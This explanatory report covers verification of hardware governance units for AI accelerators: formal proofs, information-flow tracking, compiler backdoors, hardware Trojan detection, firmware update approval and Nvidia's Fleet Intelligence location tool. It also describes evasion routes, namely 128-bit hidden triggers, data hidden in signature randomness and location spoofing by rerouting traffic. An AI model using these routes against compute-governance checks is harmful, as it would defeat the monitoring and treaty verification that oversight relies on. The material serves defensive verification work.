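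Reading the design is more promising, because the comparison has to appear somewhere in it. But readers miss things even when a design is public. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to look for security bugs in three open root-of-trust projects. A root of trust is a small security processor that checks a machine's firmware as it starts. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 bugs they had not known about.

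An earlier bug in one of these projects, Caliptra, let unprivileged software make the processor access memory that should have been off limits, because the firmware did not check who had sent certain commands. A saboteur would want a hidden function to look like this bug, so that anyone who found it would take it for a mistake.

The agents found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeated searches also found different bugs. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a design is clean.

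### Why absence can be proved

No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it leaks. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program *P* ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs *P* and sends out a key only after *P* finishes, then check whether the new program leaks. But Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no program can determine whether a program finishes for all programs.

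This result doesn't rule out checking a particular unit, because a host doesn't have to judge every possible program. The host needs a proof only for that unit, and it can reject the unit if the designer cannot supply one.

A proof can cover all inputs without testing each one, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair. For example, if no wire leads from the workload's memory to the unit's output, no challenge can make the unit send what is in that memory.

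When such a wire does exist, an engineer can find the trigger with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. For the trigger circuit, the conditions are that two units receive the same challenge, hold different secrets and give different replies. The replies can differ only if every bit of the challenge matches the trigger, and the solver can work out all 128 bits almost immediately.

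A saboteur could hide the trigger better by having the unit compare a hash of the challenge with a stored value. To find the trigger, the solver would have to reverse the hash, which is infeasible. But the solver could not prove that the replies always match either, so it would run until someone stopped it. A host that treats an unfinished proof as a failure would reject this unit too.

### Tracking where a secret goes

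Engineers can also follow a secret through a simulated circuit. In information-flow tracking, a tool gives each wire an extra bit that records whether the secret could have influenced that wire. If the bit is set on an output wire, the tool reports a possible leak.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, explain the choice of rules using a gate whose output *y* is 1 only when both inputs, *a* and *b*, are 1. A crude rule marks the output whenever either input has a mark. The precise rule is

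*yₜ* = *aₜbₜ* + *aₜb* + *abₜ*,

where *yₜ*, *aₜ* and *bₜ* are the marks and + means "or". If *a* is secret and *b* is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever *a* is, so the precise rule leaves it unmarked.

The difference between the two rules matters for a hidden trigger. Let *a* be a bit of the stolen key and *b* the signal that the challenge matches the trigger. In any test without the trigger, *b* is 0, so the precise rule raises no alarm. The crude rule ignores the value of *b* and raises an alarm in every test, so a host looking for sabotage can detect the circuit without knowing the trigger.

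The crude rule also gives false alarms when secret and public data use the same wire at different times. Precise rules avoid many of these false alarms but slow the simulation, by a factor of 144 for one processor with 136,000 basic components. Fan and colleagues' tool starts with crude rules and makes them more precise only where a false alarm occurs. Across the processors they tested, this cut the average slowdown from a factor of about 35 to 1.8.

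That suits their aim of finding accidental timing leaks. A host worried about sabotage should be slower to dismiss an alarm as false, because a test would also show no leak if a trigger were present but inactive.

Engineers can cover all inputs by using a solver to compare two copies of the whole circuit. The copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and the solver tries to prove that their outputs always match, which would show that the design satisfies noninterference. These proofs often stall because the solver has to find, on its own, the facts about the two copies that guarantee matching outputs.

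*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest such facts, for instance that two counters always hold the same value. The solver must prove each suggestion before using it, so a bad one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. In nine test cases, which included parts of OpenTitan (another open root of trust), this method completed two proofs that had previously failed to finish in 12 hours.

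Dai and colleagues also run each check on a deliberately leaky circuit to confirm that the check finds the leak. The host and inspector could test their own checks the same way, by planting a 128-bit trigger in a copy of their design.

Tracking also catches real mistakes. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a flow analysis that found a path from an encryption circuit's registers to a place that software could read.

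A tool that only checks whether secret data can reach an output would flag every report from a unit that signs them, because every signature depends on the signing key. The designer instead has to prove, for the whole device, that the key affects the output only by producing the correct signature.

### What has been proved about whole systems

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. Its developers proved that the kernel follows its specification, and that a program cannot learn another's secrets through the kernel's memory if the access rules forbid it. A computer checked every step of the proofs.

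These proofs don't cover timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache so that it can read the data faster. A spying program can fill the cache, let another program run, and then time its own reads to see which of its data the other program displaced. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) describe a defence called time protection in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs, clears the smaller ones when it switches programs, and makes every switch take the same time.

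Time protection needs hardware support because common Intel, AMD and Arm processors hold some state that no instruction can clear. Other researchers extended an open processor design with an instruction that clears such state, using 0.4% more silicon. Buckley and colleagues then modelled time protection mathematically for a single processor core whose programs share nothing, but they had not finished linking the model to seL4's existing proofs.

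They also give an example of how a system can meet its specification and still leak. If the specification for a random-number generator says only that it returns some whole number, a generator that returns a secret key meets it. Signatures have the same problem. If the specification lets a governance unit use any random number when it signs, a unit that hides stolen data in that number still meets the specification.

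Proofs about small security modules have come closer to what governance hardware needs. These modules are single-purpose devices that hold keys and perform tasks such as signing. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presented Knox and used it to prove three such modules correct, including a token that generates one-time passwords. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presented Parfait, which extended the method to a module that signs certificates.

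Both projects compare the real device with an imaginary one, called an emulator. The emulator has no access to the secrets and can only query the specification, but it must reproduce every signal on the real device's wires on every clock cycle. If such an emulator exists, someone observing the wires learns nothing that the specification does not already reveal. The proof covers any sequence of inputs, so it rules out a 128-bit trigger that reveals the key.

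Timing is difficult to check one part at a time. Athalye (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis that timing leaks can come from the program, from the compiler that translates it for the processor, or from the processor itself. Some Arm processors, for instance, take longer to multiply certain numbers, so a program that runs in constant time on one chip can leak on another.

In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that the timing of a small processor depends only on facts listed in a public contract, such as which memory addresses a program uses. They could not finish the proof with their first version of the contract because it left out settings that determine where the processor jumps when something interrupts it. A secret stored in those settings could have affected the timing.

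| System | Size | What the proof shows | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Roughly 10,000 lines of C, over a million lines of proof | The kernel does not pass secrets through its memory | Timing, and a processor that works as documented |
| Knox password token | 2,950 lines describing the circuit, 360 of software | The wires reveal only what a short specification allows, timing included | The specification, the proof tools and the manufactured chip |
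| Parfait signing module | 13,500 lines describing the circuit, 2,300 of software | The same, for a 40-line specification | The same, plus power draw, heat and radio emissions |
| Granite processor | A four-stage processor with a basic set of instructions | Timing depends only on the facts in a contract of about 700 lines | A model of the memory, a 200-line translation program, power draw and physical access |

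### A governance unit small enough to prove

A location unit does much the same job as Parfait's signing module: it receives a message, signs it with a stored key and replies. Formally verifying a complete location unit therefore looks realistic if the unit has its own simple processor. A separate processor also avoids most of seL4's timing problem, because the unit shares no cache with the workload.

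Such a proof would fill a gap in the earlier remedies for hidden messages in signatures, because a host cannot tell from outside whether a deterministic signer follows its fixed rule. Parfait's specification computes each signature's random number from a secret key and a counter. The proof shows that the device does exactly this, and so has no choices left in which to hide data.

Parfait's module needs tens of millions of clock cycles to produce a signature. At 100 million cycles a second, 20 million cycles take 0.2 seconds, which is far too long for a location check. As with the old 6502 processor, the unit would have to reply first and sign later. This would make the specification longer, though probably still short enough for both sides to read.

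The guarantee processor of Petrie and colleagues would be much harder to prove. It may have to examine 100 gigabytes of traffic a second, and Athalye and colleagues say their methods would need new ideas to handle even fast conventional processors. A designer could put the fast data path and the reporting logic in separate circuits and prove only the reporting logic, but the host would then have to control everything the data path sends. A complete proof of the firmware on the accelerator itself is not feasible for now.

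### From the proved design to the installed firmware

A proof about firmware is useless if the unit runs different code. People review source code, but a processor runs the binary that a compiler makes from it. A host that receives only the binary has to trust the chipmaker that it matches the source.

Reproducible builds remove this dependence. The chipmaker publishes the source code, the exact compiler version and the build instructions, and arranges the process so that anyone who follows it gets an identical binary. This takes care because compilers often insert the date or a folder name, or process files in an arbitrary order. The host can then build the firmware itself and compare every bit with the chipmaker's binary. An exact match also leaves no spare bits where someone could hide an instruction.

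However, if the host and the chipmaker use the same tampered compiler, they will get the same tampered binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself. The back door then does not appear in any source code.

David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling. A host can use it to check a suspect compiler if the host has that compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler.

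1. The host builds A's source code with B. The result works like A, but its binary looks different because B made it.
2. The host uses that result to build A's source code again.
3. It compares the new binary with the original binary of A.

If compiler A has no back door and its builds are reproducible, the two binaries should be identical. A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, but the host then has to find the cause. The test misses a back door in A only if compiler B contains the same one, which is unlikely if unrelated teams in rival countries wrote the two compilers.

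A proof about a program's binary makes this test unnecessary for that program. Lau and colleagues analysed the binary of an encryption program, so their result holds whichever compiler produced it.

Circuits need a similar check, because software also turns a circuit's description into a layout of transistors. Chipmakers already use tools to prove that the layout matches the description, and a host could repeat this with another company's tool. This proof does not cover whether the factory then made that layout.

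The last step is to confirm which firmware is installed. The host could request a copy from the unit, but a malicious unit could return the approved firmware while running something else. A connection that lets the host read the memory chip directly would be better, as long as the unit has nowhere else to store a program. The chipmaker must leave the firmware unencrypted so that the host can compare it with its own build.

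A more robust design would give the unit no permanent program memory. Each time the unit starts, the host's computer would send it firmware that the host built itself. Start-up code in read-only memory would check the firmware's signatures before running it. The host would know what it sent and would only have to trust the start-up code, which is short enough to prove correct. This would also remove the large storage area where a hidden function could keep stolen data.

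The inspector also needs to know which firmware is running. Some roots of trust compute their signing keys from a secret in the chip combined with a hash of the firmware, so changing the firmware changes the keys, and the inspector will notice. This protects the inspector from the host, but it doesn't protect the host from the chipmaker, which could compute the right keys for any firmware if it kept a copy of the chip's secret.

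### Updates and who approves them

An update changes the code that the host has examined, so the host must check the proof again. How long that takes depends on the design. Verifying Parfait's signing module takes up to 100 hours (about four days) on one processor core and needs no human work. But adding time protection to seL4 broke parts of a proof that had taken many years to write, and repairing it was a research project.

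Updates that leave the specification unchanged are easier to approve. The supplier would have to send a new proof with the new firmware, and the host would run the proof checker on its own computers. Lau and colleagues took less than a day to add a feature to their processor that predicts a program's next steps, and they didn't have to change the contract. Adding interrupts did change it. For a governance unit, changing the specification changes what the host agreed to, so the two sides should negotiate the change as they did the original report.

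The unit should accept a firmware update only if both the chipmaker and the host have signed it. On most chips today, only the chipmaker signs firmware, so its government could order it to sign a version that leaks the host's secrets. If only the host signed, it could install firmware that falsifies reports. Under a treaty between rivals, the inspector would have to sign as well.

OpenTitan already uses separate keys for the chip's maker and its owner. The maker signs the first changeable part of the firmware, and that part checks the owner's code before running it. But the owner cannot veto the maker's part, so a governance unit would need to require both signatures on the same code.

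A chipmaker could also prepare a malicious firmware version for just one host. If a public list contained the hash of every approved version, a host could refuse any firmware not on the list, and outsiders could examine every version on it. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states develop verification software together or in public, with cash prizes for people who find flaws.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that their guarantee processor might need an update about every three months. Under New START, inspectors sent their equipment 30 days ahead. A similar period would give the host time to rerun a proof and look for flaws the proof doesn't cover. The host would then spend about a third of the year examining updates, which is manageable for one small unit but not for large firmware that changes constantly. MacDonald and colleagues' agents checked more than 800 proposed changes to three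 open projects in four months.

The host must also not be able to delay updates forever. If it refuses an update without giving a specific reason, the inspector could stop accepting reports from the old version after an agreed date. Neither side could force code onto a chip, but both would lose the benefits of the agreement if they could not settle the dispute.

Many chips refuse to reinstall old firmware, because an attacker could use it to bring back a known flaw. If a host installs a new version and then finds a leak in it, this rule could prevent the host from returning to the old one. The two sides could solve this by signing the old code again under a new version number, which the unit would accept as an update.

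**When a fix cannot wait.** The right response to an urgent flaw depends on who is in danger. If outsiders could use the flaw to steal the host's secrets, the host has good reason to act quickly and should be free to shorten its own review. If the flaw lets the host forge reports, the host has a reason to delay, and the inspector cannot hand over the fix without showing the host where the flaw is. The inspector should then give the reports less weight and be allowed extra visits until the host installs the fix.

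A host that installs a firmware fix before examining it can still limit how much the fix could leak. If the cloud company from the earlier example can predict every bit of its units' reports and releases them in groups of 100 chips, unexamined firmware could leak at most 40 bits a day. Because the company's limit is 64 bits per key, it could run the firmware for one day but would have to change its keys to run it for a second.

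The state that wants to hide its training runs tolerates no leakage. Until it has checked the fix, it should switch the units off and let inspectors visit its chips instead. This works only if the host can disconnect the unit without stopping the accelerator, which is impossible when the unit is a guarantee processor on the only data path.

MacDonald and colleagues note that errors in a chip's circuits or read-only start-up code cannot be fixed in chips already made. A governance unit's designer should therefore prove those parts correct before manufacture, and put the unit on a replaceable module so that a serious error does not require discarding the accelerator.

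## Checking that the manufactured chip matches the design

A host can prove that a governance unit's design is clean and still receive a chip that doesn't match it. The factory may have made a different circuit, or someone may have swapped the chip on its way to the host. A malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan, and no update can remove it.

### Where a change can enter

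Most chip companies do not own factories. They send the finished layout to another company, which makes stencil-like masks from it and uses them to print the chip layer by layer. Other firms then test, package and ship the chip. *ZTEE*, an essay by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots about chips that users could verify, estimates that as many as ten parties may handle a chip in those last steps.

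| Where a change can enter | What could happen | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in block, such as a memory controller | The supplier's circuit does more than its documentation describes | A proof or review that includes the block's source code |
| Design software | The software adds logic while producing the layout | Another company's tool that compares layout and design |
| Masks and fabrication | Someone edits the layout file, or the factory departs from it | Images of the finished chip |
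| Packaging | Someone adds a second chip beside the approved one | An X-ray of the package |
| Delivery | Someone substitutes a lookalike | A check of the chip's key, and images of a random sample |

In August 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, released a catalogue of threats to custom chips. It has 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The agency wrote it to protect American government systems, and a foreign host that used it would probably also treat the NSA as a possible attacker. Rambus, which licenses circuit designs to chipmakers, notes that the guidance mainly covers packages that contain a single chip. It would therefore cover a small governance chip in its own package, but largely not an H100 package, which also contains stacks of memory chips.

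Designers are in a better position to hide a Trojan than factories are. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the threat from a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together at 10 out of 10. Without the manufacturer the rating falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The paper argues that a designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can choose one as a trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra parts into a finished layout. The ratings are based on judgement and only rank the threats.

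This ranking is a problem for a host that distrusts the chipmaker, because the chipmaker is the designer. Comparing an Nvidia chip with Nvidia's layout would show whether the factory followed the layout, but it would not detect a Trojan in the layout itself.

Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan outside research when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-designed Trojan is hard to find and few buyers look for one.

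### Changes that leave little to see

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known studies as evidence that a Trojan can escape ordinary inspection. In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that someone can change how a transistor behaves by altering only its doping, the trace impurities that control how silicon conducts. Every transistor and wire keeps its shape, so an ordinary image looks normal. In the 2016 A2 study, researchers instead added a circuit so small that an inspector could easily overlook it among the surrounding parts. They had a working chip made, and the ordinary test programs they ran did not trigger the Trojan.

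Designers can try to lay out a chip so that an attacker has no room to add a Trojan. *T-TER* (2019) proposes tamper-evident wiring as a defence against changes like A2. But *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested more than 60 layouts against four Trojans and found that every existing defence left gaps, and that some did nothing. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the much newer 7-nanometre generation, in which 23 designers in four teams defended layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weakness. Careful layout probably makes a Trojan harder to insert, but it cannot replace inspecting the manufactured chip.

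Someone can also compromise a chip without changing it, by keeping a copy of the signing key that the manufacturer loaded into it. Flashbots recommends that the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, ideally after the buyer receives the chip. A governance unit could generate its key in front of both the host and the inspector, who would record the public key together.

### What a microscope can find

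The best public test of inspection dates from 2023, when Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with their layouts. The chips came from four process generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means smaller, denser circuits. (The H100 belongs to a 4-nanometre generation.) The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they changed the layout files in 40 places instead. They then searched for the mismatches without using any knowledge of where they were:

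1. They ground and etched each chip from the back until its lowest layers were visible.
2. They took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and aligned them with the layout.
3. Software compared each standard cell, a ready-made block that performs a simple logic operation, with the cell that the layout put in that place.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. All three misses were at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000.

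At that rate, a governance unit with 100,000 cells would produce about 33 false alarms, which a person could check by eye in an afternoon. The rate is too high for a large chip, because every billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

Dorschel and colleagues later returned to the same pictures to find out why the smallest chip was harder to check. They identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, tiny metal contacts that show up as bright dots. They averaged 50 examples of each type, so that dirt on any one example had little effect, and flagged any cell that matched another type better than the one named in the layout. This method found all 40 changes. It raised fewer false alarms than the original method on three chips, but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright specks looked like contacts.

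However, the researchers also found cells in all four chip generations that do different jobs but look the same or nearly the same. Most of these lookalikes do opposite jobs, such as passing a signal on and reversing it. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical contact patterns, so cleaner pictures of the same kind would not tell them apart. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in smaller generations, though they tested nothing below 28 nanometres.

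The remedy adds little area to a new chip. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in those five pairs from a 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A governance unit's designer can bar these cells before manufacture, but a host cannot change the cells in accelerators it has already bought.

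They assume an honest designer and an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another. Their test does not cover altered doping. Some microscope techniques can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good pictures of a whole chip to be expensive and hard to get.

### What each method needs for comparison

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so a host cannot install what it has inspected. The alternatives leave the chip working but reveal less.

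| Method | What it can reveal | What the host must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy after grinding | Individual cells and wires | The layout file, and proof that it matches the reviewed design |
| X-ray imaging | Extra or misplaced parts in a package, or fine circuit detail with a particle accelerator | The layout, or images of a package known to be good |
| Infrared imaging through the silicon | Larger features | The layout, or a chip known to be good |
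| Electrical comparison of power draw or timing | Changes that affect the chip during the measurements | Measurements of chips known to be good |

Electrical comparison is the only method that looks practical for thousands of chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes power measurement because the more conclusive methods need special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time for each device. But a Trojan that waits for a rare trigger may barely affect the power draw until it is triggered. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests as a complement to imaging, and I don't expect a host to get much more from them than that.

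Getting a reference to compare chips against is often the harder part. Chips compared only with one another will all pass if they all carry the same Trojan. Comparing them with the design's layout solves this, but factories keep their process details confidential, and their contracts stop designers from publishing layouts. The most advanced process Flashbots found with open documentation was a 130-nanometre process. Without the layout, a Malaysian cloud company could therefore grind down any number of Nvidia chips and learn only whether they differed from each other.

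### How many chips to destroy

The chips a host destroys are evidence about the rest only if it picks them at random. Suppose a fraction *f* of a very large batch carries a Trojan, and the microscope always finds it. By the same arithmetic as for sampled records, *n* chips miss every altered one with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. To get that down to 5%, the host needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*),

which is roughly 3/*f*. A host with only 4,000 chips needs somewhat fewer, because each clean chip it destroys leaves the altered ones more exposed among the remainder.

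| Share altered | Samples needed, very large batch | Samples needed, 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 288 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 2,100 |
| One chip | | 3,800 |

At $30,000 each, 288 accelerators would cost about $8.6 million before imaging. At $50 each, 288 separate governance units would cost $14,400, though the microscope work would cost far more than the units themselves. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that stripping and photographing one chip takes extensive time and resources.

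The figures also assume that inspection catches every Trojan in the sampled chips. If it caught a Trojan only half the time, finding one present in 1% of chips would take 598 samples instead of 299. If a change does not show up in the microscope images, no number of samples will reveal it.

Sampling at the factory is unlikely to catch an attacker who alters only the chips meant for one host. If a factory makes a million units and someone alters 100 of them for a particular host, a random sample of 299 from the whole output would include an altered unit only about 3% of the time. Those 100 units make up 2.5% of the host's own 4,000, so a random sample of 117 from the host's units would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. The host should therefore draw the sample after delivery, when the supplier can no longer direct clean units to the laboratory.

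If only one chip is altered, a host that destroys 299 of its 4,000 chips to inspect them still has only a 7.5% chance of finding it.

The host can do much better if only one unit needs to communicate with the inspector, such as the one that reports the fleet total. It could order 20 such units, install one at random and destroy the other 19 by examining them under a microscope. This extends the paired-unit selection used in warhead trials. If the supplier altered two or more units, the host would examine at least one of them. If the supplier altered exactly one, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the host installed it. The host would have to repeat this whenever the unit needed replacing, but that would still be far cheaper than destroying 3,800 units.

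Limits on output also make a lone Trojan less useful. With the daily all-or-nothing release described earlier, a Trojan could leak only one bit a day, too slowly to reveal a key that the host changes every 90 days. A Trojan with its own radio would bypass this limit, so the host still has to shield the unit or listen for transmissions.

### Stronger checks for the chips that matter most

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a survey from Oxford, covers attacks from design through manufacture and countermeasures against them. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes combining several, with the strongest assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage.

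The NSA's guidance follows a similar principle. It will eventually define three levels of assurance, and Rambus lists five factors behind the first level: the attacker's access, technology, and investment; the value of the attack's effect; and how precisely the attacker can choose a target.

Dorschel and colleagues suggest a sequence of measures that could make up such tiers. Every important chip would get signed layout files, strict access controls, a record of changes and routine electrical tests. Designers would also avoid lookalike cells, which costs almost nothing. Microscope inspection would be added next where the stakes justify it, and doping-sensitive imaging would be used only in the few cases that need more.

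In an AI data centre, the accelerator belongs in the top tier because it handles the weights and the customers' data, but it is also the chip that inspectors are least able to examine. A governance unit is much easier to examine, but moving it to the top tier makes sense mainly if the host also limits what the accelerator can send out by other routes.

Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities, and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. An authority could hold the confidential layout, compare it with chips from the host's delivery, and tell the host only whether they match. This resembles an information barrier, but it protects the chipmaker's secrets instead of the host's. The host would have to trust the authority, and because the comparison destroys the chip, the chip could not be used to settle a later dispute about where it came from.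 *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a Flashbots forum, describes destructive methods as probably the most potent and also the hardest to build a protocol around. Rival states could each send their own laboratory a random share of the same delivery, so that deceiving them all would take more than one dishonest laboratory.

### Ways to avoid inspecting advanced chips

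The unit that signs reports could be a separate chip made on an older process, which would be easier to check. The 2023 team found every change at 40 nanometres and above, and at 130 nanometres the two sides could publish the whole layout. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 rather than 28 nanometres can cost about 20 times as much and make it five to ten times slower or more power-hungry. Those penalties would be impractical for an accelerator but hardly matter for a unit that signs one short report a day.

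The older process does create a problem for the inspector, because larger features are easier to probe. A host with the unit in its own building could more easily extract the signing key and forge reports. A tamper-detecting enclosure would help, provided the host can choose its random samples before the units are sealed.

An old chip also can't do much computation itself. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a design in which a fast, untrusted chip does the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proof. The trusted chip could then send only the agreed answer, so anything hidden in the proof would stay on site. This mostly helps the inspector, since a correct result does not show that the fast chip has no other way to leak. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the extra computing required limits the method to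 small computations for now.

The host and inspector could each supply a governance unit. Both units would read the same meter and produce the same report. The host's computer would forward the report only if the two texts matched exactly, so a Trojan in one unit could block a report but not change its wording. Each unit would add its own signature, using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per unit for each report. The inspector would reject a report that lacked either signature, so the host could not forge a report by tampering with its own unit alone.

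The protection depends on the two units being independent. If both came from the same factory or the same design software, a single attacker could alter both. Rekhi and colleagues warn that collusion between stages of the supply chain makes threats more severe. Older processes also help, because factories in many countries can make 90-nanometre chips, but very few can make the newest ones. Like the gateway's processor, the inspector's unit should never leave the site in working order.

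The Secure Gateway Device uses passive taps and needs no processor that both sides trust. The host inspects some glass and a building instead of billions of transistors, which seems worthwhile.

But taps cover only what travels along the links. They cannot provide the signing key that a location check needs, because that key must stay with the accelerator. For location checks, the host still needs a chip it can inspect, and its best option at present is probably a small, old-fashioned one.

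## What can be shown about Nvidia's location tracking

Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to run its location software, so a host can try the checks described so far on a real system. People often confuse arguments about that software with an older dispute over whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden functions, as China's government suspects. The location software is an ordinary program on the server that holds the chips, so evidence about it does little to settle that dispute.

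### From the H20 to Fleet Intelligence

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export rules. American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking two months earlier, which seems to have fuelled the regulator's concern, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The regulator did not publicly demonstrate a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and that no chip should, because hackers could find and use them too.

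By December 2025 Nvidia had written software that could locate chips, and TRT World reported that the company had been demonstrating it privately for months. An Nvidia official said the software estimated a chip's position from the communication delay to servers that Nvidia runs. It relied on the chips' confidential-computing functions, Nvidia's version of a trusted execution environment, and customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented the software that month as a way to keep GPUs running well, without mentioning smuggling or delay measurements. According to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

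Nvidia released the software free to all customers in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Later that year it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they want to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports this, citing Bloomberg.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress that week about how the company's chips had reached China. The formal requirement is probably not the only pressure to install the tool. Earlier that month the US Commerce Department had introduced licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia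 told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped to get a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require this kind of tracking. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected a chip had reached a prohibited user, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill leaves the method open. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn company statements, and a signal from the chip itself as acceptable. Chipmakers would have 180 days to comply after the bill became law.

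Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. At the start of December 2026, nine months after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, the Act had still not become law. The Senate was considering whether to add it and two other chip-security measures to the annual defence bill, which would improve its chances because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

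In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor in the House, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It has decided to require its own customers to use a location tool, which supports Foster's account only if the tool can locate a chip whose owner is trying to falsify its location.

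The Act would not let anyone switch a chip off. But Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. A host that accepts location checks therefore has some reason to worry that stricter controls might follow.

### What the agent collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent, a program on each server, sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item the agent collects and the reason for collecting it.

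| Type of data | Examples | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPU serial numbers, server names | Which chips a company has and how it groups them |
| Network | Public and private internet addresses | The likely country, and part of the network's layout |
| Software | Driver and firmware versions, time of last restart | Which known flaws a server may have |
| Activity | Power draw, memory use, traffic between GPUs | When the chips are busy, and with what kind of work |

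The agent records the share of time that the tensor units, the circuits that multiply matrices, are busy, with separate figures for different kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia describes the integer figure as important for analysing "quantized inference", which means running a trained model with rounded weights. A high integer figure would therefore suggest that a customer is serving a model rather than training one.

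By default, the agent sends its data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The telemetry studies described earlier took readings at least once a second, so their accuracy results do not directly apply to the agent. Readings a minute apart would still reveal the timing and size of a training run.

Who sees the location by default is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. But by default the software sends Nvidia each server's public internet address, which usually reveals the country. The report may mean that Nvidia does not work out server locations unless the customer asks. Customers cannot check this, because Nvidia already has the addresses.

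When neoclouds are required to use the tool, its results are also for the US government, because they are used for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Customers can also download an inventory signed by Nvidia and pass it to a regulator, as NVIDIA's *Reports* explains. Anyone can check the signature with free software, but it does not show that the chips are in the locations listed. Nvidia does not log these signatures publicly, so a customer cannot tell whether Nvidia has signed a different report about the same chips for someone else.

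### Where the location comes from

The service stores a location for each machine, but the list of collected data includes no delay measurement. In response to the December 2025 announcement, Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, pointed out that Nvidia had not specified whether it used "customer input, network data, cloud provider metadata, or other methods", according to Vietnam Star.

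Customers can label each group of servers with a "compute zone" when they enrol them, and NVIDIA's *Inventory* confirms that the agent supplies these labels. If the location is based on these labels, an inspector is relying on the owner's word. If it is based on internet addresses, an owner in China could make the servers appear to be in Malaysia by routing their traffic through a server there.

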